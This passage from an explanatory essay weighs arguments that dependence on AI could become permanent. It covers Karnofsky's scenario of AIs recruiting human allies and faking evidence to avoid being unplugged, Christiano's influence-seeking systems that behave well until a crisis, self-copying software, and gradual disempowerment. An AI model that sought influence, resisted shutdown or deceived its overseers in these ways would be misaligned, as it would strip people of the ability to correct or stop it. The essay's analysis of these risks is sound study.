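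Past growth is little help in choosing between these cases. A commenter on the essay mentions an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that accelerating growth might continue for about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or five doublings, before something limits it. The estimate is based on how much growth followed the agricultural revolution before population became a bottleneck. The commenter finds this less convincing than studying particular bottlenecks, and thinks Epoch itself expects growth to go further.

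Mining and electricity are two of those bottlenecks. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that new mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Better planning and cheap robot labour could shorten this, but permits and local opposition cause some of the delay. If 8 billion robots each used 400 watts of electricity on average, they would need 3.2 terawatts, nearly as much as the world now generates. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies here too, since each new factory needs land, infrastructure connections and usually permission.

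These obstacles would also give people time to respond. People would see thousands of new mines and power stations long before robots outnumbered humans, and they could refuse permits or parts while the machines still needed them. A government that wanted the growth might override their objections, which is one reason Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states would have an advantage.

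### Software that copies itself

Software can multiply much faster than robots because copying a file takes seconds and requires no manufacturing. Evaluations have found that leading AI models can carry out many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers, and sometimes all of them in simple test conditions.

Copying a model does not create chips to run it. If each running copy needs eight chips, 8,000 chips can run 1,000 copies, and another copy must wait or slow the others down. The model also needs electricity, cooling and repairs, all of which people provide. It might rent or steal more computing power, but people would still own and maintain the machines.

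Copies of software scattered across many owners' computers could be hard to remove. The owners would have to find them, and might have to shut down services they depended on to be sure of removing them all. They could still do this, and even if they didn't, the copies would eventually stop without new chips and human maintenance. Software could keep running indefinitely without people only if machines also made the chips and ran the power stations.

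## Could dependence become permanent without superintelligence?

None of the failures described so far was permanent. Engineers repaired the cloud services and the power grid, the Pentagon replaced its AI supplier in about seven months, and robot factories still rely on human suppliers. An argument that dependence could become permanent has to explain what would stop people from ending it. The main arguments differ on how capable the machines must be and whether they need goals of their own.

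### Accounts with and without hostile machines

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that machines could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He uses rough estimates of 10³⁰ calculations to train it and 10¹⁴ a second to run one copy, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The amount of computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, and these could earn money to rent more computers. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, there would be only 3 million, which is closer to the size of the US military than to that of a rival civilisation.

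Karnofsky expects the AIs to guard against people unplugging their servers by recruiting human allies who rent servers for them, or by faking evidence that a company's machines are doing their normal work. He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, and he leaves the reasons for another essay.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes one scenario without such aims and one with them. In the first, machine learning makes measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, much easier to pursue than the goals people care about, such as fewer crimes. If a waterworks rewarded its software for reducing complaints, for example, the software might make the complaints form impossible to find. People correct the measures for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complex for human reasoning, and people delegate those too.

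In Christiano's second story, training favours systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. These systems cooperate until a war or disaster causes many automated systems to fail together. People can rebuild after an ordinary breakdown, such as the 2003 blackout, but in this story the influence-seeking systems are still running afterwards and people can't get rid of them.

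*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a disaster that no person or machine plans. Companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, and with robots they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Critch changes who automates first, but the ending is the same each time because competition keeps pushing in the same direction. In one version, people ask their governments to shut the web down, but this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The web eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch says less about why the companies' owners, who need these resources too, lose control of what their firms pursue.

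The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects less severe harms to accumulate. In her scenario, as summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), AI contributes to manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, distrust, economic instability and violations of rights, which weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Existing systems can already contribute to most of these harms, so her scenario seems to require the least capable AI. But for the collapse to be irreversible, there must also be a reason the survivors could not rebuild.

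The table adds the theory of gradual disempowerment, which the next part explains.

| Account | AI it assumes | Does the AI need aims of its own? | Why people cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | Better than people at steering institutions | No, only poorly chosen targets | Correcting the targets becomes too complex |
| Christiano, influence-seekers | Able to outwit its overseers | Yes | The machines survive the breakdown |
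| Critch | Able to run companies and, with robots, industry | No plot, but goals that differ from people's | People need the companies to live |
| Karnofsky | Human-level, in very large numbers | Yes, by assumption | The machines win a conflict |
| Kasirzadeh | Advanced, but perhaps below human level | No | Weakened institutions collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | A better or cheaper substitute in nearly every role | No | Institutions no longer need people |

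Critch, Karnofsky and Kulveit all assume AI that could replace people in nearly all intellectual work. Such AI isn't superintelligence if each system is only about as good as a capable person, but it comes close. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would count a large group of such systems as a "collective superintelligence" if together they vastly outperformed any existing organisation. None of the three accounts is about single-purpose systems like the waterworks software.

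### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and carriers of ideas. Because that need has never gone away, it is hard to tell how much it protects people.

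The paper puts consumer spending at about 70% of US output and labour's share at about 60%. People mostly earn money by making things for other people, then spend it on what they want. If machines did the work, wages would no longer pay for this spending, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

States would lose a reason to listen to their citizens. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike costs it about $6.7 billion in tax. If automation has cut wage-tax revenue to $5 billion, the same strike costs it about $0.4 billion. Governments also rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated forces might not refuse such an order.

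The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had thousands of American members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If machines could create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could flourish without keeping any human followers alive. The paper's early example is "Sydney," a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Text about it entered training data, and some later models easily adopt the same character. The harm was small, and much of the spread came from people posting about it.

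Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss in one area weakens the defences in the others. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This replaces the lost wages, but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising against the taxes. If voters ask the state to control harmful AI-made culture, they give the state more influence over what they read before the next election.

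People might get richer even as they lose influence over the economy. If the economy grows tenfold while the share that serves human wishes falls from all of it to a fifth, people have twice as much as before but little say in what the economy does. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

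The best real comparison is with "rentier states," which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of from taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens AI systems process, makes the same comparison but wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens without giving them much power, which better fits relative disempowerment. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. Its example supports the paper's advice to pass token taxes before governments lose the incentive.

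The argument is much weaker if automation is partial. A state that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages still has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and willing to work.

### What would make it permanent

The case for permanent dependence depends on whether recovery keeps getting harder, because even a low chance of recovery makes eventual success very likely if it stays constant. If people have a 10% chance each decade of regaining control, they will probably do so within a century, and the chance that they still haven't after 500 years is about 0.5%. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every decade, there is about an 81% chance that they never regain control.

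It could get harder because people don't notice the loss, can't agree on a remedy or can't carry one out.

Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while. Wages may be a poor warning too. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Employment could look healthy during that period. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking other measures, including AI's share of output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. People would probably notice a loss that mattered to them eventually, so failure to notice is more likely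 to delay a response than to make dependence permanent.

Agreement may be harder. Two countries that could limit automation are in the same position as Hila's two consultancies. In any single year, each does better by refusing limits, whatever the other does. Suppose they face the same choice with the same payoffs every year, and each would respond to a betrayal by abandoning limits for good. Then both do best to keep the limits, provided each values next year at least half as much as this year. But if one year's advantage is enough to win a war or dominate an industry, the other country may never get the chance to retaliate. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

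Even a united population might be unable to end its dependence. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because nearly all the world's workers would be AIs that opposed the reversal. This argument assumes that the AIs have preferences. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a summary of a draft paper, argues that disempowerment could be permanent even if people can shut the AIs down. Dependence could produce this result if the losses from a shutdown grew each year, as the stopping rule implies. But people who wanted a shutdown enough could still accept those losses, so the losses alone are unlikely to make disempowerment permanent unless they involve something like mass starvation.

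### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, gives the fullest reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He grants that people would stop earning wages but argues that they would still own the machines. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He sees no reason why competition would force people to let AIs own property, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and then take the profits.

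*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes one way AIs might come to control property. It proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp," and acknowledges that successful A-corps would accumulate resources. But it argues that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could tax and redistribute the wealth.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, so this defence works only if people still control the state. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose half of all capital belongs to owners who insist on understanding what their AI does and earn 5% a year, while the other half belongs to owners who let AI act freely and earn 15%. After 50 years, the careful owners are about 11 times richer but hold only about 1%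 of the total. The other owners are still people, but they may have little idea what AI is doing with their money.

Formal titles can outlast real power. Britain collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. However, English kings lost their power visibly, and to other people who wanted it for themselves. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688.

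Davidson thinks it more likely that a few officials and owners will gain power over everyone else. He asks why presidents and company heads with truthful AI advisers would let competition disempower them too. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run institutions to pursue their own survival and growth, whatever their nominal leaders want. But they don't describe in detail how a leader who sees this coming would fail to prevent it.

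For most citizens, rule by a small group might feel much like rule by machines. But outsiders would have some hope of regaining influence, because the group's members can quarrel and might change their minds. AI police could reduce that hope considerably.

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its users intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. In a 2024 estimate quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. Both numbers are personal judgements, and their wide disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either.

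### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe societies sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition. The feedback loops in their accounts only make things worse, whereas real societies argue, organise and change course. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck partly over AI and won contractual protections. Jedlička expects skilled professionals who lose their jobs to organise better than earlier workers did.

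The government sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers, and mechanisation continued. The farm labourers had more success, since many farmers were slow to bring back threshing machines. Protest can delay a machine in one trade, but nobody has had to reverse automation across a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

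Jedlička also thinks automation would create its own defenders. Workers and firms whose incomes depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with a strong interest in expanding its use. Such a bloc might make conflict more likely, but opponents of reform would also have voters as well as money on their side.

Differences between countries may protect people better. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Disempowerment would be permanent only if every region lost the ability to recover. A country that kept its own engineers and training colleges could teach the others, much as teaching shortens recovery in Park and colleagues' model of lost skills. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would become poor and weak compared with its rivals, but it would not have to match them as long as they left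 it alone.

### Whether machines that need people can exclude them

Machines cannot run entirely without people as long as they need people for repairs and parts. Critch avoids this problem by imagining a self-sufficient production web, but no existing industry is close to self-sufficient.

People can do indispensable work and still have little power, as enslaved people did on American plantations. A strike also favors the side whose supplies last longer. If a town's waterworks can run for six months without maintenance, but the town has only a week's food because the same software manages deliveries, technicians who strike will probably give in long before the machines fail.

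The need for maintenance is a better argument against permanence. If machines wear out without human work, people who refuse to maintain them, and survive long enough without that work being done, will eventually be rid of them. The arrangement therefore lasts only as long as somebody keeps the technicians working, by force, pay or persuasion. In most versions that would be a person, so the outcome again looks more like concentrated human power than the disempowerment of everyone.

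### Whether trustworthy AI could help

Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control if the AI understood their interests and pursued them competently. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders of a loss of control and help them negotiate a way out. He also expects millions of superintelligent AIs, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, to work on making AI trustworthy. They would either succeed or pose the more familiar danger of seeking power, so he thinks AI is unlikely to remain mildly untrustworthy.

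This rescue depends on superintelligence. Less capable AI could offer less help, though it would also be less able to replace people. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replies that even completely loyal personal AI representatives might fail to solve important collective problems. Two rival governments could each have an honest AI adviser that correctly told them not to be the first to slow down. If people could not check the advice, as reviewers often can't, they would have to trust the adviser's claim that they were still in control.

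Davidson also tries to strengthen the argument he criticises. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies selling systems that increasingly flatter their users. In this scenario, people who hand over more control get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify it, such as not caring what happens in 20 years. They choose AIs that play down the danger, and the cautious minority keeps shrinking. He found this more convincing than he had expected. The scenario explains why people might ignore good advice that is easily available.

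### One route from delegation to permanent loss

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces gradual loss of control to three stages, in which AI gains general abilities, displaces workers and leaves people without autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki say a complete account must also explain how people's influence shrinks after they transfer authority, and then why every realistic means of restoring that influence disappears. The table combines their requirement with the evidence from earlier sections.

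| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisations delegate decisions and check too few of them | Observed | Robodebt, MiDAS and experiments on automation bias |
| 2. Workers lose skills, and newcomers never learn them | Small losses observed, near-total loss modelled | Studies of doctors and students, Park and colleagues' equations |
| 3. Services share suppliers, and stopping becomes expensive | Observed | Cloud outages, the Pentagon's removal of Claude |
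| 4. AI and robots replace nearly all workers, and wages collapse | Modelled | The wage model in *Gradual Disempowerment* |
| 5. Governments stop responding to citizens they no longer need | Conjectured | A loose comparison with oil states |
| 6. Reform fails because those who refuse it pull ahead | Modelled for simple games, conjectured for whole societies | Arthur's lock-in and the prisoner's dilemma |
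| 7. Machines maintain and replace themselves | Conjectured | Designs for self-reproducing factories |
| 8. The chance of recovery falls towards zero everywhere | Conjectured | No direct evidence |

The biggest jump is from step 3 to step 4, because the first three steps need only ordinary software and the fourth needs AI and robots that can do almost every job. Evidence that people depend on cloud computing or fail to check a machine's work is therefore little help in predicting whether the later steps will happen. If adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue it will be, people will also have more time to respond.

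If each of the last five steps had an even chance of following the one before, the sequence would run from step 3 to step 8 about 3% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 33%. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, and there are other routes. For example, a small group of people might hold power without step 7 by forcing technicians to maintain its machines. Hostile AI could skip steps 5 and 6 by taking control directly.

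Step 8 has to be true everywhere, so it is probably the easiest step to prevent. One region with working farms, trained crews and enough political independence to keep them would preserve a way out of dependence. The region would have to start before its last experienced workers retired and keep paying for skills that seemed unnecessary in most years.
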